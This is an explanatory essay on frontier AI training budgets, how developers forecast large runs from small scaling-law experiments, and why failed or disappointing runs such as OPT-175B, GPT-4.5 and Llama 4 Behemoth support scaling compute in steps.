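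Denain and Wu (2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*) put the final runs of all OpenAI's models from about that period at 9.6% of the $5 billion. They found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed what they spend on research compute. The rest of the spending goes to experiments, generating training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of dollars spent. Final runs probably have a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more of the time.

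Because the final run is such a small part of the compute bill, the bill can rise while the run gets smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, in a year when its spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Anthropic's bill is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of that went into any one model.

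Capital spending is an even less direct measure of spending on training, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, which buy the hardware and put up the buildings. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, some of it for future capacity, such as data centre leases and power contracts. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts available to OpenAI at the end of 2025 had cost other companies around $70 billion, while OpenAI paid $16 billion that year to use it.

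Capital spending has also grown more slowly than the other sums. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it quadrupled between GPT-4's release and February 2026, while the cost of the most expensive training run rose about tenfold. Training costs could rise faster because frontier developers started with a small share of the world's chips and have been renting a growing share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that even at the end of 2025, the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half.

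The finding that developers bought most of the growth would have been much the same if the growth had been jagged, so it doesn't explain why the growth was smooth. If OpenAI had gone straight from GPT-3 to a run the size of Grok 4 in 2021, nearly all of the increase would have come from more chips and a longer run, and spending would still have accounted for most of it. This accounting also can't fully separate the causes, since developers might have spent less if chips hadn't kept improving.

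Growth through spending makes the smoothness harder to explain. AI developers have little control over how fast chips improve, but they set their own budgets and could have changed them suddenly by almost any amount. OpenAI's 2024 research budget could have paid for a training run several times larger than GPT-4.5, but as far as outsiders know, OpenAI didn't attempt one.

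## What small training runs reveal about large ones

A developer with the money for a much larger training run still has to judge whether the model will be worth the cost. It can't test the full-size model in advance, so it trains a series of small ones and extrapolates from the results. If extrapolation worked perfectly, the developer could go straight from small experiments to the largest run it could afford, and runs between the largest proven scale and the target would waste chips.

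Developers can forecast a large model's error in predicting text quite well, in one published case from training runs 10,000 times smaller. They are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do, and some faults don't show up in small models at all.

### Fitting the curve

Researchers usually forecast the loss, which is the same kind of average error as OpenAI's log-perplexity. To calculate it, they take the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test text, then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in ten.

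To forecast the loss of a large run, a developer first settles on a recipe (architecture, data, optimiser and settings) and picks several small compute budgets. At each budget it trains models of different sizes. For the same compute, a bigger model has to make do with less text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this for nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget the losses form a valley, because a very small model lacks capacity and a very large one sees too little text. The bottom of the valley is the best loss that the budget can buy. The developer then fits a curve through the bottoms:

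loss = E + k × compute^(−γ)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The rest shrinks as compute grows, and γ determines how fast. The developer forecasts the large run's loss by putting its compute into the formula. A careful developer also leaves the largest of the small runs out of the fit, to check whether the curve predicts its loss.

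For a worked example, there are good public constants from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who refitted the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / parameters^0.3478 + 2085.43 / tokens^0.3658

If the developer always picks the best split between parameters and tokens, this reduces to the simpler formula, with γ = (0.3478 × 0.3658) / (0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.178. At 10²¹ FLOP, the best split is about 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, and the loss is 1.817 + 0.488 = 2.305. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the second term by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, cutting it by about a third.

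Suppose the developer's small runs stop at 10²¹ FLOP and the true exponent is 0.168 instead of 0.178. An error of that size would be ordinary, since Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a standard error of 0.02 for each of their two exponents.

| Compute, relative to the largest small run | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Compute lost, in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.141 | 2.149 | 12% |
| 100x | 2.032 | 2.042 | 23% |
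| 10,000x | 1.912 | 1.921 | 40% |

The last column compares the actual loss with the forecast curve. At 10,000x, the model is only as good as the developer had expected from a run with 40% less compute. The error in the loss stays near 0.01 because the removable loss shrinks as compute grows. With training compute growing 4.2x a year, a 40% shortfall amounts to about four months of growth.

Errors in E can distort predictions far more. Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted E = 1.69 and, in effect, γ = 0.155. At 10²¹ FLOP, these constants predict a loss of 2.295, close to the corrected 2.305. At 10²⁵ FLOP, they predict 1.838 instead of 1.912, and the corrected curve doesn't reach 1.838 until nearly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Both sets of constants describe the same experiments, although Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct 240 data points from the colours in a published figure. They traced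 the discrepancy mainly to fitting software that stopped too early. The printed paper added to the error by rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size.

So a good fit near the data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem when they repeatedly fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed within the range of the data but diverged beyond it, because the estimates of E varied widely.

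### How the first scaling laws misled developers

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues popularized this kind of forecasting in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of compute over many orders of magnitude. Their formula has no constant E, and its exponent is 0.050, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the whole loss by 11%. They knew the curve would have to flatten eventually.

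Leaving out the constant makes a large difference to forecasts far beyond the measured runs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents, and nearly all the studies that omit the constant get about 0.05. Extending a curve of that kind from the same loss of 2.305 at 10²¹ FLOP gives a forecast of 1.45 at 10²⁵, far below the lowest loss that Besiroglu and colleagues think any amount of compute can reach on this data.

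Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and trained most of the large models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, whether the models had 175 billion parameters or 530 billion.

The earlier advice to spend most additional compute on larger models was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this at full size, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.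 Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes the error in Kaplan and colleagues' earlier estimate of the best model size partly to the learning rate. Developers normally lower the learning rate over the course of a run, which improves the final model. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and treated losses from partway through a run as the results of shorter runs. Those losses were too high because the learning rate had not yet come down. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship between compute and the best model size curves slightly at larger scales.

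The mistake wasted little compute in small models and more in large ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting the balance was equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times for one the size of Google's PaLM. The corrected constants put the PaLM figure at about 1.7 times. Either way, developers built several of the largest models of their day on a bad extrapolation, and it took runs of intermediate size to expose it.

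(Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is no longer what developers aim for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the finished model. Many developers now train smaller models on far more text, because customers then cost less to serve.)

### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. OpenAI fitted the formula with the constant to models trained by the same methods as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute implies that the largest of these models took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 150 times less than GPT-3. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly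 after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the published chart shows GPT-4's final loss on the fitted curve.

The wide range of the small runs probably helped OpenAI extrapolate. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the chart covers about ten orders of magnitude, so the small runs spanned about six and OpenAI extrapolated across the other four.

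OpenAI's successful forecast is limited evidence. OpenAI didn't say how large the error was, and outsiders can't repeat the forecast without the details it withheld. A company would also have less reason to publish a forecast that missed. And because OpenAI made this one after the training run had begun, it can't have persuaded the company to start the run, though earlier versions may have helped.

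Better-documented tests cover smaller increases in compute. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a formula to models of particle collisions trained with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five more with up to 113 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. This is a clean test of the method over two orders of magnitude of compute, though on collision data rather than text.

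Getting results like these takes many small runs. Lourie and colleagues found that with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 it appeared but forecast poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Doing this many runs is feasible because one training run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs of a 34-million-parameter model. Even so, in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), which also models how the loss depends on the mix of data sources, the small runs together used about as much compute as the large ones they were meant to predict.

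### Copying settings from small models

All these forecasts assume that the developer will choose settings for the large run as well as it did for the small ones. It can usually afford only one large run, so it can't find good settings by trial and error, and the best settings for a small model may be bad for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a simple network from 256 units per layer to 8,192, and the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. At the small network's best learning rate, the large network trained very badly or not at all.

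The same size of parameter update changes a wide network much more than a narrow one, because each unit adds up signals from every unit in the layer before. If n signals are random, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only as the square root of n. The standard setup shrinks the starting parameters to allow for this growth. But training makes the signals line up, and then the sum grows in proportion to n.

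Yang and colleagues rescaled the starting weights and learning rate of each type of layer according to its width, so that an update changes every layer by about the same amount at any model size. The best learning rate then stays nearly the same as the model grows, so a developer can tune a small model thoroughly and copy its settings to the large one.

Tensor Programs V tested a method for copying training settings from small language models to larger ones. Settings tuned on a model with 13 million parameters and copied to one with 350 million gave better results than the published version of BERT-large, and the tuning used as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. With settings tuned at 40 million parameters, a 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as the pretraining. The theory covers only changes in width,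 and the support for copying settings across depth, batch size and length of training is experimental. Settings that prevent a model from memorising its data, such as dropout and weight decay, don't carry over.

### Provoking large-model failures in small models

Large training runs sometimes become unstable at settings that were stable for small ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues looked for a way to predict this. They trained small models at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, most of them far too high for normal use, and observed what went wrong.

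Wortsman and colleagues reproduced in small models two training failures known from large ones. The first involves attention, which is how a language model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The raw scores behind those weights can grow until the model puts all the weight on a single token and stops learning. Other researchers had seen this in an image model with 22 billion parameters. In the second failure, the raw scores for the next token drift to very large negative values. Wortsman and colleagues produced this in a model with 2.4 million parameters. The fixes that worked in large models also worked in the small ones. With the fix for attention, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3.

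They also tracked how the largest attention score grew with model size and used the trend to predict that a bigger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the bigger model at that rate, it became unstable. This method is useful, but it only predicts slow breakdowns, not sudden spikes in the loss, and researchers have to know which quantity to track.

Researchers haven't settled whether large models are harder or easier to tune. Wortsman and colleagues found that the final loss became more sensitive to the learning rate as models grew. Lourie and colleagues found the opposite, with 7.9% of randomly chosen settings coming close to the best result at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. The two groups measured different things. Wortsman and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps and included extreme learning rates, while Lourie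 and colleagues increased the data along with the model and counted the settings that came near the best. Perhaps a large model has more good settings but fails more severely outside them. Neither group tested models close to frontier size.

### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for pretraining don't cover reinforcement learning. The largest public attempt to forecast it is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour.) They measured the pass rate, meaning the share of a model's attempts at maths problems that succeed. A pass rate can't rise above 1, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

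pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 45,000. When a shorter run was repeated three times, the curve's ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way.

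This kind of forecast is much weaker than OpenAI's for GPT-4. Khatri and colleagues predicted the later part of a run from its earlier part, extrapolating by at most a factor of three, so a developer can make such a forecast only after starting the full-size run. They left scaling laws across model sizes to future work. A year later, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) still found no widely accepted public scaling law for reinforcement learning.

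Developers have still scaled up reinforcement learning in large steps. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. This counts against the idea that developers move slowly wherever they can't forecast results. But a tenfold increase is less risky when the starting amount is small. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

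### From loss to ability

A forecast of a model's loss doesn't establish what the model will be able to do, which is what customers pay for. OpenAI did forecast one ability of GPT-4, its success at writing short Python programs, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method also works only for problems that the small models have solved at least once, so it can't forecast abilities they lack altogether, which are often the reason for training a larger model.

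Other abilities don't follow a simple curve. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, OpenAI's models got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how test scores relate to loss and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes forecasting such scores as an unsolved problem.

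Predictions are more accurate when the large runs are only a few times larger than the small ones. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to compute, using runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. For runs up to 6.7 times larger, the average error was below 3 percentage points. The fit leaves out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, which again excludes abilities that have barely begun to appear.

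When the training data stay the same, models with equal loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, settings and architecture, according to earlier work that Lourie and colleagues rely on. This relationship breaks down when the data change, and developers change their data frequently. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a practitioner's essay that its author describes as partly "vibes", gives a plausible reason. Early in training, a model that gets better at predicting web pages also gets better at mathematics, because web pages contain some mathematics. Later it mostly learns rarer details of gossip and forum posts, and its mathematics improves very slowly.

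### Faults and methods that change with size

Small runs usually have plenty of fresh text, while a very large run may have to go through its text several times. Developers can forecast the effect of this repetition if they also repeat text in their small runs. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a formula fitted to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters forecast the loss of models up to 20 times larger, with up to 64 passes through the data. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, though the paper describes the result as a clean transfer. That error is larger than all the loss that compute could still remove at 10²⁵ FLOP in the worked example above, which was 5% of the total. *InfoLaw* (2026) has a much more accurate formula, which accounts for both the quality of the text and its repetition. Its average error was 0.15% on combinations it had not been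 fitted to, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Bugs are harder to plan for. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes leaks, in which a programming error lets a trace of the coming tokens into the model's input. A small model lacks the capacity to exploit the leak and trains normally. A large one learns to use the trace to predict those tokens, then fails when it has to write text of its own. Curves fitted to the small runs wouldn't predict this failure, because the leak had no effect on those runs.

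Small experiments can also lead developers to choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found that training with small batches of problems worked better at first but later fell behind training with larger batches. Letting the model write longer chains of reasoning slowed early progress but raised the performance it could eventually reach. A developer who compared these options using little compute, without fitting a curve, would have chosen the worse one both times.

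Even with a fitted curve, the choice between two designs may be unclear. Lourie and colleagues compared putting a language model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals at a steady size, before each block and after it. Researchers had taken almost three years to settle on putting them before. Lourie and colleagues got the same answer from models with at most 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. But when they extended the two curves, the older arrangement eventually came out ahead if each curve had its own constant E, though not if they shared one. They preferred the modern arrangement because it was better near the data and easier to tune, which is a sensible judgement rather than a forecast.

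### How far ahead developers can see

The distance differs greatly from one quantity to another. The table converts each step into years of growth at 4.2x a year, the rate for frontier models since about 2018.

| Quantity | Source | Step | Years of growth | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of GPT-4 on code | OpenAI | 10,000x | 6.4 | no figure, but close on the chart |
| Loss on particle collisions | *Predict before you train* | 113x | 3.3 | 0.66% at most |
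| GPT-4's success at short programs | OpenAI | 1,000x | 4.8 | small for most groups of problems |
| Benchmark accuracy | *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* | up to 6.7x | 1.3 | under 3 points on average |
| Pass rate in reinforcement learning | Khatri and colleagues | 2x to 3x, within one run | 0.5 to 0.7 | ceiling varies by 0.02 |

GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4 about 25 times as much as GPT-4. Developers could probably have forecast the loss after either increase. Uncertainty about loss is therefore a weak explanation for why they scaled up in steps, at least since OpenAI showed in 2023 how large an increase such forecasts can cover. It was a better explanation in 2020, because the scaling laws of the time were wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training data.

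The stronger argument for scaling up in steps is that small runs can miss a large model's abilities and faults. General forecasts of benchmark accuracy have been tested over little more than a year's growth, and a developer needs more than benchmark accuracy to judge whether customers will pay for a model. Small training runs, however many, also won't reveal a leak that only a large model can exploit. The developer can find such a fault only by checking carefully or by training a model closer to full size.

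## Failed large runs and the case for scaling in steps

A developer that can't find every fault with small runs can scale up gradually and check what changes. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave the best-known argument for this in *Demis Hassabis*, a 2024 episode of Patel's podcast, when Patel asked him why Google hadn't made its Gemini model ten times larger straight away if scaling works.

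Hassabis thought one order of magnitude was "probably about the maximum" increase to attempt between one era of models and the next. His first reason was that only so much compute fits in one data centre, and splitting a run between several is difficult. He also said that hyperparameters have to change as models grow, and that developers add new methods at each size, so they never simply repeat what worked before. Forecasts that reach several orders of magnitude ahead sometimes fail, and some abilities appear suddenly. Developers therefore need results from intermediate sizes to correct their settings.

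### The premises

Leaving hardware aside, the argument looks like this:

1. The best recipe changes as models grow, and small runs show only part of the change.
2. A developer that uses the wrong recipe for a very large run will probably waste much of what the run costs.
3. An intermediate run exposes many of the remaining problems for a fraction of that cost.
4. So a developer should increase the size of its runs by a limited factor each time, perhaps ten.

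When Sevilla retold Hassabis's interview to Filan, he added that failed runs are expensive, which Hassabis hadn't claimed. The argument needs this premise, because if they were cheap, a developer could attempt a huge run, see what broke and try again. When Patel asked about the biggest surprise in Gemini's development, Hassabis said there hadn't been a single big one.

He did give another reason to experiment at larger sizes, unrelated to failure. Some ideas work in bigger models but not in very small ones, and he considered these more valuable. A developer that tested everything at small scale would throw them away.

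The cost of a failed large run depends on how it fails. Crashes cost little, unstable training costs more, and the worst outcome is a run that finishes normally but produces a model nobody wants.

### Crashes

Large training runs often crash. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, and each training step needs results from every chip, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Only three required significant manual work from engineers, and software handled the rest. Meta said that more than 90% of the time still went into useful training, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3-related interruptions to Llama 3*.

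Crashes waste little training time because the software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and goes back to the latest one when something breaks. In Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, the best interval between saves for this run is four minutes. Each save takes 2.5 seconds, so saving takes up about 1% of the time. A crash destroys two minutes of work on average, so one crash every three hours loses another 1%, for a total of about 2.1%. In principle, a big enough cluster would crash so often that it spent most of its time saving and recovering, but Epoch AI doesn't expect hardware failures to limit scaling.

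### Unstable training

In an unstable run, the hardware works, but the loss suddenly jumps or starts climbing and doesn't come back down. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) documents an example in unusual detail. Meta trained OPT-175B, its imitation of GPT-3, on 992 A100s in late 2021 and later published the on-call engineers' 114-page logbook.

Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the engineers' estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The loss also diverged repeatedly. Each time, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and continued. They also tightened the limit on the size of individual updates. They briefly tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back. A newer version of their training software reduced the instability and ran faster.

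Glenn Lockwood's *OPT-175B* puts the run's compute at 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 34 days at the best speed that Zhang and colleagues reported, 1.47 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. The run took between 56 and 63 days, depending on how one counts, so restarts, repairs and slow stretches together added at least three weeks. Zhang and colleagues had to rescue the run many times but never had to abandon it, and the model performed about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tests.

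Google had similar trouble with PaLM. Its researchers reported that the loss spiked about 20 times in the largest version but not in the smaller ones, which is the kind of problem Hassabis had in mind. They got past each spike by restarting about 100 steps earlier and skipping a few hundred batches of data. In a talk, sam.onl (2026) also describes GLM-130B, a Chinese model whose loss spiked more and more often during training. Only some of those spikes went away on their own.

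Instability therefore usually delays a run by days or weeks, provided that someone is monitoring it. Any loss of quality may matter more than the delay, because a run that engineers have patched many times could produce a worse model than a clean run would have. Developers can only find out by repeating the run.

Small runs prevented some of the trouble with OPT. Zhang and colleagues left out several sources of text because these caused spikes in a version with 1.3 billion parameters. But @Scale, an engineering conference series, lists a talk about the project whose topics include the limits of applying small-scale results to a large model.

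### How OpenAI prepared GPT-4.5

OpenAI staff described their preparations for GPT-4.5 in a video after its release. Excerpts appear in Lockwood's notes, *GPT-4.5*, and in a machine-made summary, Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. The team started the project about two years before the release, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming, and aimed for a tenfold jump from GPT-4. They spent about a year preparing before the main run. They did "very large de-risking runs" to uncover problems in advance and studied whether each improvement still helped as models grew.

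OpenAI nevertheless started the main run with unresolved problems, as it almost always does, according to the staff. No single cluster was big enough, so the run had to span several, and the software used to train GPT-4 had to be changed to support that. New hardware also fails more often in its first months. Early on, the status tracker showed an estimated run time of about two years, which shrank as the engineers fixed problems.

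One bug in OpenAI's run caused several symptoms that seemed unrelated, including a crash once every hundred or thousand steps. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the correct answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a fault in a simple addition function in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Very few users ever trigger the faulty code.

This is first-hand testimony, though OpenAI chose which problems to talk about. It supports the view that developers consider large trial runs worth a lot of time and money. It also weakens the case for them a little, because a year of preparation didn't uncover all the problems, and the team fixed the rest while the main run continued. Some changes made during the run helped more than expected. About half the signs that looked alarming turned out to be harmless, so stopping a run too quickly can also be a mistake.

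### Disappointing models

Engineers can't fix a disappointing model by going back to a checkpoint, and they may not know the model is disappointing until they have spent the whole budget.

GPT-4.5 is a debatable example. The run succeeded technically, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model proved scaling could continue. But *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had warned that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks". It was also expensive to run. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input text as it did with GPT-4o, and ten times as much for output, according to Lockwood's notes. OpenAI lacked the computing capacity to offer the model at launch to anyone but subscribers paying $200 a month, and Altman had already said that it would be the company's last model built mainly by enlarging pretraining, according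 to Fortune (2025).

Those facts are public, but whether OpenAI considered the model a failure is a matter of inference. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster.

If he is right, GPT-4.5 is a good advertisement for scaling in steps. OpenAI treats each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase in compute, so GPT-4.5 was half of the next step on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4.5 cost roughly $390 million in chip rental, so at the same price per FLOP the full hundredfold run would have cost about $3.9 billion. OpenAI learned for a tenth of that how much a larger pretrained model was worth to its customers. (It probably didn't have enough chips for the larger run anyway.)

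Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a clearer failure, but most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources. Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 and only previewed Behemoth, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta claimed that Behemoth was better than GPT-4.5. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. The Journal's sources blamed problems in training, according to Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model Behemoth, says WSJ*. Meta didn't comment and had never publicly promised a release date, as Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) points out.

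In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results. AIM's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* summarises that report along with an analysis by SemiAnalysis, which blamed several untested decisions:

- To save memory, Meta divided text into blocks and let the model look back only within the current block, so it lost track of arguments that crossed a boundary. Meta reportedly lacked the tests that would have shown this.
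- During the run, Meta changed the way the model assigns tokens to its specialised parts, known as experts.
- It also switched during the run to text from its own web crawler, and had never tried its cleaning methods on that much data.

SemiAnalysis also criticised Meta's "poorly managed scaling ladders". A scaling ladder is a series of increasingly large runs that a developer uses to test a method before relying on it.

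Behemoth was a small step up in compute. It used 288 billion parameters for each token, and Lockwood's *Llama 4* gives its training data as more than 30 trillion tokens. Six times the product of the two is about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. A rule against increasing compute more than tenfold in one step would therefore not have prevented this failure. If SemiAnalysis is right, Behemoth failed because much of the recipe changed at once and the changes weren't tested at intermediate sizes. That explanation supports what Hassabis said about recipes, but it makes his limit on compute look like a crude safeguard.

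These cases are a poor sample of large runs, since companies have little reason to announce a failure. Outsiders know about Behemoth because Meta advertised it too early and people talked to reporters.

### What an intermediate run is worth: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and has a 50% chance of success if the developer attempts it directly. If the developer first pays $100 million for an intermediate run, the chance rises to 85%. A developer that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1 / 0.5 = 2 direct attempts on average, or 1 / 0.85 = 1.18 attempts after the intermediate run. The expected cost of a success is then:

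direct: $1 billion / 0.5 = $2 billion

in steps: $100 million + $1 billion / 0.85 ≈ $1.28 billion

The intermediate run saves about $720 million. The direct attempt would be cheaper if its chance of success were above 78%, because $1 billion / 0.78 is also about $1.28 billion.

The figure of 85% matters less than one might think. Because the intermediate run costs only a tenth as much as the full one, it pays for itself even if it improves the odds slightly:

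| Chance of success if attempted directly | Chance needed after the intermediate run for it to pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 90% | 99% |

If a developer is more than about 91% confident that the large run will succeed, no intermediate run at this price is worth it. So a developer should skip the intermediate run only if it is already very confident or expects to learn almost nothing from that run.

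The calculation makes strong assumptions: that a failed run wastes its entire budget, that the developer learns nothing from it, that the intermediate run is useful only for its lessons, and that delay has no downside.

If the developer instead learns as much from a failed direct attempt as from an intermediate run, every later attempt has an 85% chance of success. The direct route then costs about $1.59 billion, still more than the $1.28 billion for scaling in steps. The case for steps is stronger if the developer can sell the intermediate model, as OpenAI sold GPT-4.5.

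Catching failures early weakens the case for an intermediate run. If engineers can recognise a doomed run before it has used about 12% of its budget, going straight to the full size is cheaper. They may well be able to do this for crashes and instability, since both show up during the run. The case for an intermediate run therefore depends mostly on runs that produce disappointing models, and on whether a smaller run would have revealed the problem. Meta might have learned from a smaller run that Behemoth would disappoint, if it had also had suitable tests. It's less clear that OpenAI could have learned from one how GPT-4.5 would compare with a rival's model at coding.

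Delay can matter as much as money. If the full run takes six months and the intermediate one takes three, the direct route takes 12 months on average, including failed runs, and scaling in steps takes about ten. But the direct route has a 50% chance of succeeding in six months, while scaling in steps takes at least nine. A company that profits only from being first might reasonably choose the direct route.

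If preparation takes a year, as it did for GPT-4.5, scaling in steps takes about 19 months on average, seven more than the direct route. The $720 million saved justifies the wait only if each month of delay costs less than about $100 million. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at around $3.7 billion, or a little over $300 million a month, so a delay that cut monthly revenue by a third would have cancelled the saving.

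Developers don't publish their success rates, so outsiders can't replace the invented numbers with real ones. Even developers may have little more than guesses for the 50% and the 85%.

### What developers spend on experiments

Developers' spending before the final run gives some idea of how much they value the lessons. In the illustration, the preparation costs a tenth as much as the final run, but OpenAI's actual preparation costs far more than its final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that for every dollar OpenAI spent in 2024 on the final runs of released models, it spent more than nine on other research compute. That other research took up about two thirds of all the compute OpenAI paid for that year, including compute for serving customers.

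The estimate is uncertain partly because OpenAI spread its research cost over "multiple years". It reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. Epoch AI assumed the research cost was spread over two years and doubled it, which puts final runs at 9.6% of research and training compute. The share would be 8% if Epoch AI had assumed three years, and 12% with no adjustment. The documents also date from September 2024 and include forecasts for the rest of the year. Even with these uncertainties, final runs account for a small share of the compute.

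The two Chinese companies with public figures are similar. MiniMax's share of 22.6% falls to 12.2% without its video models, which is about the same as Z.ai's. (The adjusted figure is probably somewhat too low, because the research spending still includes work on video.)

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has explained this spending much as Hassabis does. Transformer quotes him as saying that a developer should use experiments to make sure its methods are right before betting on a large run. A 2026 OpenAI post describes testing improvements at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour, and then adding the successful ideas to a core training run.

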